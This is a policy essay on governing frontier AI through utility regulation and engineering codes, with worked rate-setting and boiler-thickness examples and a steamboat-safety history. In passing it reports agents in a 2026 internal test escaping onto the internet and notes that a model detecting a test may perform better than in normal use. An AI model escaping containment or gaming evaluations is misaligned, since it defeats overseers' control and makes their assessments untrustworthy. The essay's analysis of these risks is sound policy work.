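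On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants countries to develop it within a year, though he leaves office at the end of December. His proposals include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise take part. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says countries could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Most of these proposals are for setting standards. "Independent oversight" could mean anything from a panel of experts to an inspectorate, and member states have not agreed to either.

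The summit's call to action urges investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. In a video message, President Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before entering a market. This requirement resembles the trade pressure in Trager's proposal, but it does not include a certifying organisation.

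In September the United States and China made narrower commitments, announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, whose statements match closely except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The quoted wording does not define an incident or require either side to report one.

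The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) describes as minimum guardrails. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Of the stronger powers proposed for an international agency, only the power to restrict supply is already in regular use, and the United States and its allies exercise it without an agency.

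## Utility regulation: controlling a service that others depend on

Public utility regulation sets rules on price, access and service to limit the power a company can have over customers who need what it controls. Governments use the same kind of power when they restrict exports of chips that other countries need.

"We see a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water," Sam Altman said at an infrastructure conference in Washington in March 2026, according to Moneywise's *Sam Altman said AI will be sold like electricity and water*. He expected people to buy it from OpenAI on a meter and use it for whatever they wanted. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he also hoped to make it "too cheap to meter". Altman was describing how OpenAI wants to sell AI, not how to regulate it. An electricity company also charges by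 the meter, but a public commission usually sets its prices, and the company has to serve customers it might prefer to refuse.

### What makes a business a public utility

Electricity and water are the familiar examples of utilities, but the law once covered many more businesses. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists railways, telephone companies, banks, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses. Without a mechanical test, legislators and judges compared each new business with those they already regulated, looking for a family resemblance.

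Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, finds that these businesses tend to share three features. Other people need what they sell in order to do something else, as farmers needed railways to sell their grain. They usually sell a service rather than a good, so customers can't stock up when it is cheap or buy it second-hand. Competition between them is also weak. This may be because one firm can supply everyone most cheaply, which makes it a natural monopoly. The service may also become more valuable as more people use it, as a telephone network does, or customers may find it too expensive to switch suppliers.

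A frontier model that customers use over the internet has the first two features. Other companies build legal research tools and coding assistants on top of it and buy its answers as they need them. A model with published weights is more like a good, because a customer can download a copy and keep it. It is disputed whether competition is weak.

Economists define a natural monopoly by cost. If C(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, an industry is a natural monopoly when

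C(*Q*) < C(*Q*₁) + C(*Q*₂)

for every way of dividing *Q* between two firms. Suppose a town's water pipes cost $50 million a year to finance and maintain, and treating and pumping the water costs another $10 million. One company can supply the town for $60 million. Two companies, each with pipes under every street, would spend $110 million to supply the same water. They would probably also cut prices to win customers until neither could pay for its pipes, and the survivor could then charge what it liked. Legislators have often responded by accepting a single supplier and regulating it.

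### The tools

The oldest tool is the duty to serve, which requires a business to accept any customer who will pay and follow reasonable rules. English courts have imposed it on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century (Ramzanali and Rajan, *AI Neutrality*, 2026). A business could evade this duty by charging unwelcome customers a prohibitive price, so the law usually adds a rule against discrimination, which requires it to offer similar customers similar terms. Regulated American companies traditionally had to file their prices with the regulator, publish them and charge nothing else (Narechania and Sitaraman, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Sometimes the regulator sets the prices itself.

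Separation rules keep a company out of businesses that compete with its own customers. Under the Hepburn Act of 1906, American railways could not carry most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, because a railway that owned a coal mine had a reason to treat other mines badly. Narechania and Sitaraman consider separation easier to enforce than a ban on discrimination, because officials only need to find out what a company owns, rather than detect small differences in speed or service.

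Some rules make it easier for customers to switch providers, such as the requirement that telephone companies let departing customers keep their numbers. Universal access rules extend service to people a company would not find it profitable to serve, often in remote areas, and reliability rules require the company to keep the service running. In the United States, state commissions apply many of these tools to electricity. CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators* describes them as setting prices, approving new infrastructure and overseeing safe and reliable service. These commissions already have some indirect influence over AI, because data centres need so much power.

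### How a commission sets a price

A commission usually starts with the company's costs and works out how much revenue it needs. In simplified form,

revenue = operating cost + (capital base × allowed return)

The capital base is roughly what the company has invested in plant and equipment, less wear and tear. The allowed return pays the lenders and shareholders who financed that investment. Jamison's *Rate of Return* gives a fuller version of the formula, with separate terms for depreciation and taxes, which the simple formula includes in operating costs.

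Take a company with operating costs of $400 million, a capital base of $2 billion and an allowed return of 9%:

$400 million + ($2 billion × 9%) = $580 million

If the commission expects the company to sell 10 billion units, it sets the price at 5.8 cents a unit. The utility institute at Michigan State University explains that this price does not guarantee the company its 9% return (IPU-MSU, 2017). If customers bought only 9 billion units, revenue would be $522 million, and with the same operating costs the return would fall to 6.1%.

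### The reward for overbuilding

If the return allowed under this formula is higher than the company's actual cost of raising money, every extra dollar of capital brings a profit, so the company has a reason to invest more than it needs. Economists call this unintended incentive the Averch–Johnson effect, after the two who described it in 1962.

Suppose the company in the example can raise money at 7% and builds another $1 billion of plant that nobody needs. The commission allows a 9% return on the plant, which adds $90 million to the company's revenue and raises the price to 6.7 cents. Investors require only $70 million of this, and the shareholders keep the other $20 million.

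*Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) studied a large database of price decisions and found that regulators allowed shareholders considerably higher returns than several benchmarks for the cost of capital. Higher returns also led utilities to own more capital. Companies chose when to ask for new prices, so returns rose quickly when the cost of capital went up and fell slowly when it came down. Averch's *Averch–Johnson Effect* cautions that real outcomes depend on politics and bureaucracy as much as on economic calculation.

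Much of an AI developer's capital would be computing power. With the same gap of two percentage points, an extra $50 billion of data centres would add $1 billion to annual profit, whether or not customers needed them. A researcher who found a way to train the same model on half the chips would reduce the company's future profits. Most proposed AI treaties would limit training compute, but under this formula companies would profit from acquiring more of it.

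A commission could resist overbuilding by refusing to count unnecessary plant, or by requiring approval before construction. It would then need to decide how much computing power a frontier developer should have. Demand forecasts provide a reasonable answer for an electricity company, but for AI a commission would have to predict which research will succeed.

Technology companies are already building on an enormous scale without any such formula. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) cites investment by the five largest American technology firms of $400 billion in 2025 and a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. If demand disappoints, their investors will lose money. Under utility pricing, customers would bear much of that loss, because the commission would normally let the company recover what it had reasonably spent.

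Chips also age much faster than pipes. A company that recovers a $2 billion investment over 40 years charges customers $50 million a year for depreciation. Over five years, a more realistic life for an AI chip, it would charge $400 million a year. If a much better chip appeared after two years, the commission would have to decide who should pay the remaining $1.2 billion.

### Chips, cloud computing, models and applications

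The AI industry includes several kinds of businesses that depend on one another. Chip companies supply cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Developers use that power to train and run models, and other companies build applications on those models. The case for utility regulation is much stronger for some of these businesses than for others.

| Layer | Concentration | Utility tools that might apply |
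|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main AI chips, in 2023 | Equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce |
| Cloud computing | Three companies had 74% of the market in 2023 | Separation, published prices, easier switching |
| Models | Three companies had 88% of business spending on access to models in 2025 | Equal access for companies that build on the models |
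| Applications | Many competitors | Few, apart from rules on bundling and switching |

The chip and cloud figures come from the OECD and are rather old. For the model layer, Ramzanali and Rajan use estimates by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo estimates Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27%, Google's at 21% and Meta's at 8%. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of these percentages, which gives about 2,800. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. But OpenAI had half of this market at the end of 2023, so the leading companies' positions can change quickly.

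**Chips.** Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that chip designers and manufacturers might have to serve customers equally until supply improves. This would stop a manufacturer from refusing to supply a company that competes with its other customers. But chips are goods rather than a service, so a buyer can keep using them for years after a dispute with the seller. A government that wants more manufacturers may achieve more by subsidising new factories, as the United States did in 2022 with a $52.7 billion programme. An equal-service rule would also need an exception for export controls.

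Cloud computing is the layer that most resembles an electricity grid. Customers rent a fairly standard service, an hour of time on a particular chip, and moving to another provider can be difficult. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop models themselves, so they compete with some of their own customers. Ramzanali and Rajan report that the US Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for its best chips to serve a partner that developed models. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali (2025) favours rules on interoperability and non-discrimination, with separation if necessary.

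Narechania and Sitaraman would go further and separate cloud computing from the layers above it, so that cloud companies supplied computing power for all kinds of uses, as utilities supply electricity. The drawback of separating layers is that large integrated companies sometimes create competition in other layers. Google designs its own AI chips and has become one of Nvidia's more serious challengers, so a rule that kept cloud companies out of chip design might protect Nvidia. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore suggest that regulators could let chips and cloud computing stay together. Their open cloud would also need a safety exception, so that cloud companies could still refuse to serve unlicensed developers under a scheme like Trager's.

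The best-known dispute over access to AI models concerns Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant ran largely on Anthropic's Claude. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Within a month, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would lose direct access to several Claude models. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also said it wanted to save capacity for lasting partnerships. Some of Windsurf's users left, and the sale to OpenAI was never completed.

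Ramzanali and Rajan would have prohibited Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Under their neutrality rule, a developer that sells access to its models could not discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in access, price, speed or quality, though it could offer different levels of service at different prices. Their argument about the conflict of interest is persuasive because Anthropic sells its own coding assistant. It is less clear that a company about to join a competitor is similar to other customers, and a court would probably take a long time to decide. Windsurf now offers more than 20 models from several developers, which suggests that it had alternatives, even if its customers missed Claude.

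The conflict of interest is becoming more common. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* notes that SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, has signalled that it will probably buy Cursor, the leading independent coding assistant. Cursor's users can currently choose models from several developers, but SpaceX would have a reason to steer them towards Grok if it bought Cursor.

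Thousands of companies compete in AI applications, so there is little reason to regulate their prices. The main danger comes from companies that already control something people use every day. Google puts its own AI summaries above its search results, and Meta has built its assistant into WhatsApp. Regulators can address this with rules on defaults and bundling without treating every AI product as a utility.

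### Is the model layer a natural monopoly?

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but answering one more question with it costs little. In 2023 this looked like the cost structure of a railway. But Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) predicted a mixed outcome, with a few companies at the frontier and competition behind it. It also warned that the market could one day be the whole economy, which would make concentration unusually dangerous.

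By 2026 there was plenty of competition. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April, up from nine in January 2024, and 453 active models, up from 22. It also found that the number of developers offering the best performance at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model typically held that position for only a few months. Prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving every year.

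Customers' bills can rise even as the price of a token falls, because AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. If the price falls to a fifth but a task takes 100 times as many tokens, the task costs 20 times as much. The OECD's index also does not show how much of the price decline is due to competition, since better chips and training methods would have reduced a monopolist's costs too.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that competition will last because followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million, although that figure excluded the cost of the research that made it possible. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months.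 They add that performance rises slowly with computing power, so a developer can save a great deal by accepting a slightly weaker model.

The eight-month estimate supports a more modest conclusion than theirs. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would still cost about $600 million in six months, and $125 million in two years. Matching the leader exactly therefore requires either waiting or spending a lot of money, but a follower can stay slightly behind much more easily and still satisfy many customers.

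Goldstein and Salib's cost figures also don't quite show that AI fails the economic definition. They roughly estimate that training a leading model costs $1 billion and serving its users costs $5 billion. If serving costs rise in proportion to use, one company could supply those users for $6 billion, while four companies that each trained their own model would spend $9 billion, or 50% more. By the strict definition, this is a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib accept that duplication involves some waste, but they expect falling costs to shrink it and innovation to outweigh it. That is a good reason to let several companies compete, whether or not AI meets the definition.

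Network effects seem weaker in frontier AI than in social media. Goldstein and Salib argue that models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems and training strengthens the methods that worked. Developers need well-designed problems for this more than they need customers' conversations. That weakens the cycle they once hoped for, in which more users would supply the data for a better model, which would then attract more users. Customers also want different things from a model, and some pay for more than one.

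Published weights add to the competition, because anyone with the hardware can run the model and sell access to it. The OECD says open models lower the cost of entry and put pressure on prices. Narechania and Sitaraman are less optimistic. They point out that Meta released PyTorch, free software for building models, and that most academic researchers adopted it, which made it easier for Meta to use their work. A company can also stop releasing its models, and competitors who relied on them would then have to train their own.

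One developer could still gain a lasting lead in several ways. Ramzanali and Rajan describe a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader exploits its position for a few months and uses the advantage to entrench itself. They also doubt that leadership would keep changing hands if models became better than people at improving models. A six-month lead might then grow instead of disappearing. The OECD also expects the risks to competition to intensify, partly because the leading developers depend on a few suppliers of chips and computing power.

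On the 2026 evidence, a commission would have little reason to set the price of AI models. But Sitaraman's features do not require a natural monopoly, and three companies with most of the market can treat dependent customers badly even while competing. Goldstein and Salib criticize price and quality controls most strongly. They say much less against measures meant to increase competition, and neutrality rules have the same purpose.

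### Pricing an answer

Price control would suit AI poorly even if one company took over the market, because AI has no unit comparable to the kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever supplies it, and engineers can measure voltage faults and the length of power cuts. The usual billing unit for AI is the token, but a thousand tokens may contain a correct diagnosis or a wrong one stated with confidence.

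Suppose a commission capped the price at $10 per million tokens. An answer of 2,000 tokens would cost 2 cents. The developer could double its revenue by making the answer twice as long, or cut its costs by using a smaller model. The commission would therefore have to regulate quality as well. It could require a minimum score on a standard test, but the same request can get different answers, and a model that detects the test may do better on it than in ordinary use. The OECD's index adjusts for quality using average scores on common benchmarks. Those averages are good enough to follow prices across a market over several years, but they don't show whether a law firm got the contract summary it paid for.

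A quality standard would also have to define what a good model does, even though experts disagree about how AI will develop. Goldstein and Salib think setting such a standard would be disastrous in an industry where companies find out what works by making large bets, most of which fail. A standard written in 2023 would probably have covered chatbots but not agents. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's structure changes more slowly than its products, so rules about ownership and refusing service can last. This answers the objection for separation and equal access, but a commission setting a quality standard would still have to define an acceptable answer.

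### A duty to serve dangerous customers

Altman's remark that people could use AI for whatever they wanted fits electricity better than it fits AI. The power company doesn't ask what its customers plug in, because no one can learn how to make a pathogen from electricity alone. Someone might learn that from an AI model, so a responsible developer has to turn away some customers and refuse some requests from the rest.

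Ramzanali and Rajan's rule has exceptions for unlawful activity, for AI efforts by hostile countries, and for misuse that creates a risk of fraud or a threat to security. Older duties to serve also had exceptions, but they matter more for AI because the developer usually has the best evidence about whether a customer is dangerous, and that customer may also be a competitor. A developer could cut off a rival's security product and say, perhaps truthfully, that it was too good at finding flaws in software.

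A commission could require developers to publish their criteria, give reasons for each refusal and accept an independent review. Since an agent can do serious damage within hours, developers would need to be able to suspend service before the review. A suspension of even a few weeks could ruin a small company, so the review would have to be quick, and the reviewers would need to understand both competition and computer security.

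The same difficulty arises when a developer releases a powerful model only to selected organisations. This can be sensible if the model is good at hacking, because it gives defenders time to fix their software. The OECD warns that selective access can also favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. Equal access would remove that advantage but would also give the model to more people, some of whom might misuse it.

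### Market power and catastrophe

Some supporters present utility regulation as an answer to dangerous AI abilities. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) opens with OpenAI's warning that its models were nearly able to help novices create known biological threats. Fair prices and wide access would not reduce that danger, and wide access could increase it.

A conventional utility commission would have seen little of the July 2026 intrusion, which began in an internal test rather than in a service OpenAI was selling. The commission could have examined OpenAI's prices, contracts and treatment of customers without learning that the agents had found a way onto the internet. Utility commissions have safety duties, but they generally rely on technical rules that other bodies have written for well-understood equipment. In the United States, state commissions decide what many nuclear plants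 may charge, while a separate federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, decides whether the plants are safe to run.

Utility regulation could still help with safety indirectly. One of its traditional aims is to prevent destructive competition, in which companies cut prices or rush expansion until the service suffers. A developer with an assured income would have less reason to skip tests in order to release a model before its rivals. If a commission counted testing as an operating cost, the developer could recover it from customers. This arrangement would also weaken the pressure to innovate, which Goldstein and Salib consider a serious loss. People who think frontier AI is advancing too fast may see that as an advantage.

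### Dependence as a harm

Defenders of the utility model can fairly reply that the other templates cover accidents and criminal use of AI but not the power of the companies that supply it. Under nuclear-style inspection, one company could own every frontier model as long as all its chips were accounted for. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that such a company could raise prices, copy its customers' products and gain great influence over public information and politics. A failure at that company could also disrupt much of the economy at once.

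These harms can occur even when a model works as its developer intended. A hospital that has built its records system around one model may be in trouble if the developer withdraws it, triples the price or ends the contract. Utility law has ordinary remedies that do not require a commission to predict what the model will do, such as a minimum notice period and a right to move data to another supplier.

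Reliability rules would also make it easier to switch off a dangerous model. An official might hesitate to order a shutdown under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act if hospitals and banks had no alternative. Requiring essential services to keep a second supplier would reduce the disruption from a shutdown. The backup would need to be a different model on a different cloud, or the same fault could disable both.

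Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, blame much of today's concentration on earlier failures to regulate search engines, app stores and cloud computing, and want Congress to create a new expert agency. The OECD warns that early intervention may hamper innovation, but that a monopoly may be very hard to undo by the time it is obvious. Rules on notice and equal access are a reasonable response, since they impose little burden if the market stays competitive and would already be in force if it stopped being competitive.

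Dependence on a service is harder to regulate when the provider is foreign. The OECD expects countries without strong AI industries to benefit from imported models, but also to be more exposed to price rises, interruptions and export controls. A national commission can make rules for a foreign developer that wants to sell in its market, but it can't compel the developer to stay. *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* (Bryson, 2026) calls these companies transnational utilities and proposes a trade treaty organisation for governments that support the rule of law. The companies would give member countries a share of their income in return for legal protection and the use of the countries' infrastructure, education and data. One small country is rarely too large a market to abandon, but a developer would have a reason to accept these terms if the members together were.

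## Engineering codes: writing safe design into law

A state commission that sets the price of gas relies on an engineering code to specify how strong the pipes must be. An engineering code is a technical standard for design, construction and inspection that law has made binding. Other codes cover lifts, bridges, house wiring and boilers. A code for frontier AI would require developers to build and run their systems using methods that engineers already know to be safe, so this model assumes that such methods exist.

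### Standards, codes, certificates and licences

A standard is a written set of voluntary technical rules. It becomes a code when law makes it compulsory, usually by naming the document in a statute or regulation. American pipeline regulations, for example, require companies to follow the boiler and pressure vessel rules of a private body, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The edition named in law can become outdated. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition of the ASME Boiler* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) compared ASME's 2021 rules with the 2007 edition, which the regulations still named.

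Certification is a statement by a recognised party that a product, company or person meets a standard. ASME's *Rules for Construction of Pressure Vessels* (2017) forbids anyone to call an item ASME certified unless its maker holds ASME certification. A professional licence legally permits a person to do a certain kind of work, and a licensing board can revoke it.

Rules also differ in how much they leave to the builder. A prescriptive rule fixes the design, for example by requiring a wall of a listed steel at least a quarter of an inch thick. A performance rule fixes only the result, such as holding one and a half times the working pressure without leaking. Prescriptive rules are easy for inspectors to check, but they may stay in force after the technology has changed. In 1865 Britain required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and limited its speed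 to two miles an hour in towns. Parliament had in mind steam engines of up to 14 tons, but by the 1890s the same rule applied to motor cars weighing about a ton. A performance rule would have adapted better, but such rules need a test that people trust.

### Steamboats and the first federal safety laws

The United States learned to write safety rules largely from its failures to prevent steamboat boiler explosions. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate the causes. Over the next few years its researchers ran experiments and blew up boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

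Congress did not act until after April 1838, when all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The Steamboat Act of that year required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria. Boats had to carry "suitable" lifeboats, for example, and each inspector decided what that meant. Local judges appointed the inspectors, who could not have a financial interest in building boats. This rule excluded many of the people who understood boats. An inspector's only income from the job was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent.

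In July 1852 at least 70 people died when the steamboat *Henry Clay* was lost on the Hudson, and 33 days later Congress passed a much more specific law. Builders now had to use iron plate stamped with its quality. Every year inspectors tested each boiler by filling it with water and raising it to one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The Act also required a proper water supply to the boiler and safety valves, one of them locked in a case so that crews could not tamper with it. The government paid the inspectors, who could license engineers and pilots.

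The best evidence on both laws comes from Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, who estimated how far people travelled by steamboat on the western rivers as well as how many died. Their yearly figures give these totals:

| Period | Boiler explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
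| 1831–1838, before the first law took effect | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–1852, under the 1838 Act | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860, under the 1852 Act | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

The drop of more than 60% in the death rate between the first two rows doesn't show that the 1838 Act worked, because travel was already getting safer as craftsmen improved boilers and crews gained experience. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act but a clear one from the 1852 Act. Their projection of the earlier trend implies about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that happened.

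This probably overstates the Act's effect somewhat. A pump that kept water flowing to the boiler while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened, had spread just before 1852. Dating the change to 1854 or 1856 in the statistical model also produces a drop, though a less significant one. Still, the contrast between the laws is hard to explain without the pressure test and the paid inspectors. A man who had campaigned for the Act went further, claiming in a letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries since the Act took effect that January.

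The 1852 Act also had failures. Officials introduced a patented safety device, the Evans guard, which provoked what *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes as a revolt by working engineers. The boiler rules also did not address other dangers such as collisions, which caused 308 of the 487 steamer deaths that Scientific American counted in 1860.

Enforcement remained local and sometimes corrupt. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps, exploded near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler. The usual estimate is that more than 1,700 died. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a central authority, set uniform qualifications for them, required regular inspections of hulls as well as boilers, and let them limit the number of passengers. The figures from Langlois and colleagues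 stop in 1860, so we can't use them to tell how many lives the 1871 law saved.

The steamboat laws did not apply to factories. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME began work on a boiler code in 1911 and published its 114-page first edition in 1915. By 2001 the code ran to more than 16,000 pages. All the Canadian provinces and 49 American states have written parts of it into law, and more than 800 volunteers keep it up to date. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code outstanding, which is believable, though ASME is judging its own work.

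### How the code sets the thickness of a wall

In a cylindrical vessel 48 inches across, steam at 200 psi pushes the two lengthwise halves apart with a force of 200 × 48 = 9,600 pounds for each inch of the vessel's length. The walls on the two sides share that force, so each must resist 4,800 pounds per inch. If engineers allow a stress of 20,000 psi in the steel, each wall must be 4,800 ÷ 20,000 = 0.24 inches thick.

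The ASME formula, which Livingston and Scavuzzo (2000), in *Pressure Vessels*, set out with its terms, adds two refinements:

*t* = *PR* / (*SE* − 0.6*P*)

Here *t* is the minimum thickness, *P* the design pressure, *R* the inside radius and *S* the allowable stress. *E* is the efficiency of the welded joint. It is 1 for a perfect joint and lower for one that inspectors have examined less thoroughly. The 0.6*P* corrects for the fact that a wall of real thickness doesn't carry the stress quite evenly. For a perfect joint,

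*t* = (200 × 24) / (20,000 − 0.6 × 200) = 4,800 / 19,880 ≈ 0.241 inches

With an efficiency of 0.85, the wall must be 0.284 inches thick, so a builder who inspects the welds less thoroughly has to buy more steel. Hexagon's *Example Shell Analysis*, a worked calculation from a maker of engineering software, uses the same formula, cites it by its ASME paragraph number, and allows an extra eighth of an inch for corrosion. Engineers Edge's *Thin Wall Pressure Vessels ASME Equation and Calculator* restricts the formula to pressures below 0.385*SE*, which in this example is 7,700 psi.

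The main safety margin is built into *S*. At ordinary temperatures, ASME sets *S* at the lowest of several values, including the steel's tensile strength (the stress at which it breaks) divided by 3.5 and two-thirds of its yield strength (the stress at which it starts to deform permanently). Suppose a steel breaks at 70,000 psi and yields at 38,000 psi. The two limits are 20,000 and about 25,300 psi, so engineers must use 20,000. By the formula, the stress in the example vessel would reach 70,000 psi at a pressure of about 700 psi, 3.5 times what the vessel is meant to hold.

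Part of the safety margin covers what the calculation leaves out. ASME (1969) explained that its ordinary rules did not require a detailed stress analysis, and that the safety factor compensated for the higher stresses engineers knew existed at certain points. For vessels under complicated loads, the code requires the detailed analysis.

Engineers can reduce the margin as they learn more. The divisor was 4 until 1999, when ASME lowered it to 3.5, relying on a technical review, WRC's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998). With the old divisor, the example vessel would have needed a wall 0.276 inches thick, so the change saved about 13% of the steel. The change did not apply to vessels already in use, and the Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board reaffirmed in 2007 that owners must keep to the stress values in force when a vessel was built.

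### What the formula needs, and what frontier AI lacks

The thickness formula works because engineers know how stress in a boiler rises with pressure and how much stress each steel can take. Nobody has an accepted equation for predicting a frontier model's behaviour from its design. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add training compute, but they can't use that prediction to work out whether the model will try to break into another company's servers.

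Because engineers understand the physics, they can also learn a great deal from a single pressure test. A sound boiler that holds 300 psi should also hold 200, since lower pressure puts less stress on the same steel, so one hard test covers all the easier cases. Requests to a model have no such order. A model that refuses a hundred blatant requests for help with a weapon may still answer one that looks like homework, so passing the hardest test a developer can think of doesn't guarantee passing an easier one. This is one reason thousands of tests without a failure put only a loose limit on a model's failure rate.

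The formula also needs inputs that someone can measure. An inspector can measure the pressure with a gauge and the radius with a tape measure, and a laboratory can test the steel's strength by pulling a strip until it breaks. The specification is also short: hold a given pressure at a given temperature for a given number of years. Nobody can write a complete specification for a system that people use for everything from tax returns to chemistry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act recognises part of this difficulty by separating two kinds of risk. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their intended use, as with software that screens job applicants. It classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk by their capabilities, whatever their developers intended. A standard for screening software can at least specify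 what the software must do, such as treat equally qualified applicants alike.

A safety margin for a model would be hard even to express. If experts think a score of 70% on a hacking test would be dangerous, a developer could promise not to release a model that scores above 20%. The ratio of the two scores is 3.5, but it isn't comparable to the safety margin in a boiler, because better software tools or more time per task might raise the score to 70% without any change to the model. The experts' estimate of the dangerous score may also be wrong.

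A boiler stays much as its maker built it. Corrosion thins the steel, but slowly enough that inspectors need to measure it only every year or two. AI developers replace their models within months or even weeks, and customers keep connecting those models to new tools. In 2000 ASME was publishing a new edition of its code every three years, with additions every year, which is quick for a consensus among hundreds of volunteers. Even at that pace, a code that prescribed a frontier model's design would probably cover a model that its developer had already replaced.

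### Rules that came before the theory

Defenders of an AI code can reply that Congress did not understand boilers in 1852 either. The Franklin Institute had printed only 500 separate copies of its findings, and people were still arguing about the causes of explosions in the late 1840s. Steamboat crews knew that explosions often followed low water, but not why. The 1852 Act worked anyway, because an inspector can find a weak boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure, without knowing any theory. Ferguson (1987), in *Risk and the American Engineering Profession*, argues that no technical system behaves exactly as its designers expect, and that engineers have learned a great deal from surprises and failures, though with heavy losses.

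The steamboat precedent is a good argument against waiting for a full theory of AI, but a less convincing reason to expect similar success. Inspectors in 1852 had a test that worked without a theory, and AI has no equivalent yet. Steamboat engineers also learned from hundreds of explosions, each of which caused only local damage. Developers could learn from minor AI incidents in the same way if they reported them, but they could not safely learn from repeated catastrophes.

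Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research on boilers, and its efforts to spread the results, may have saved more lives than its regulations did. AI policy could follow this lesson at once. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued a new report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute study, and this time the government printed 10,000 copies. The suggestion is plausible but untested, since their statistical model doesn't measure the effect of research.

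### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to an engineering code for AI. Like other EU product laws, it states broad duties and leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. It can use another method instead, but then it has to show that the method works as well. The standards have taken longer to write than lawmakers expected. The EU has put off its rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027, and for high-risk AI inside products that it already regulates until August 2028, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

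General-purpose models have a temporary substitute, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, so it is not a code in the engineering sense, but it gives developers that sign a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. These include models above the Act's compute threshold and any smaller models that the Commission designates, based on criteria such as their abilities, their autonomy and whether they have at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

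For example, Commitment 8 of the chapter requires developers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The people with these jobs must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Developers must also promote a "healthy risk culture".

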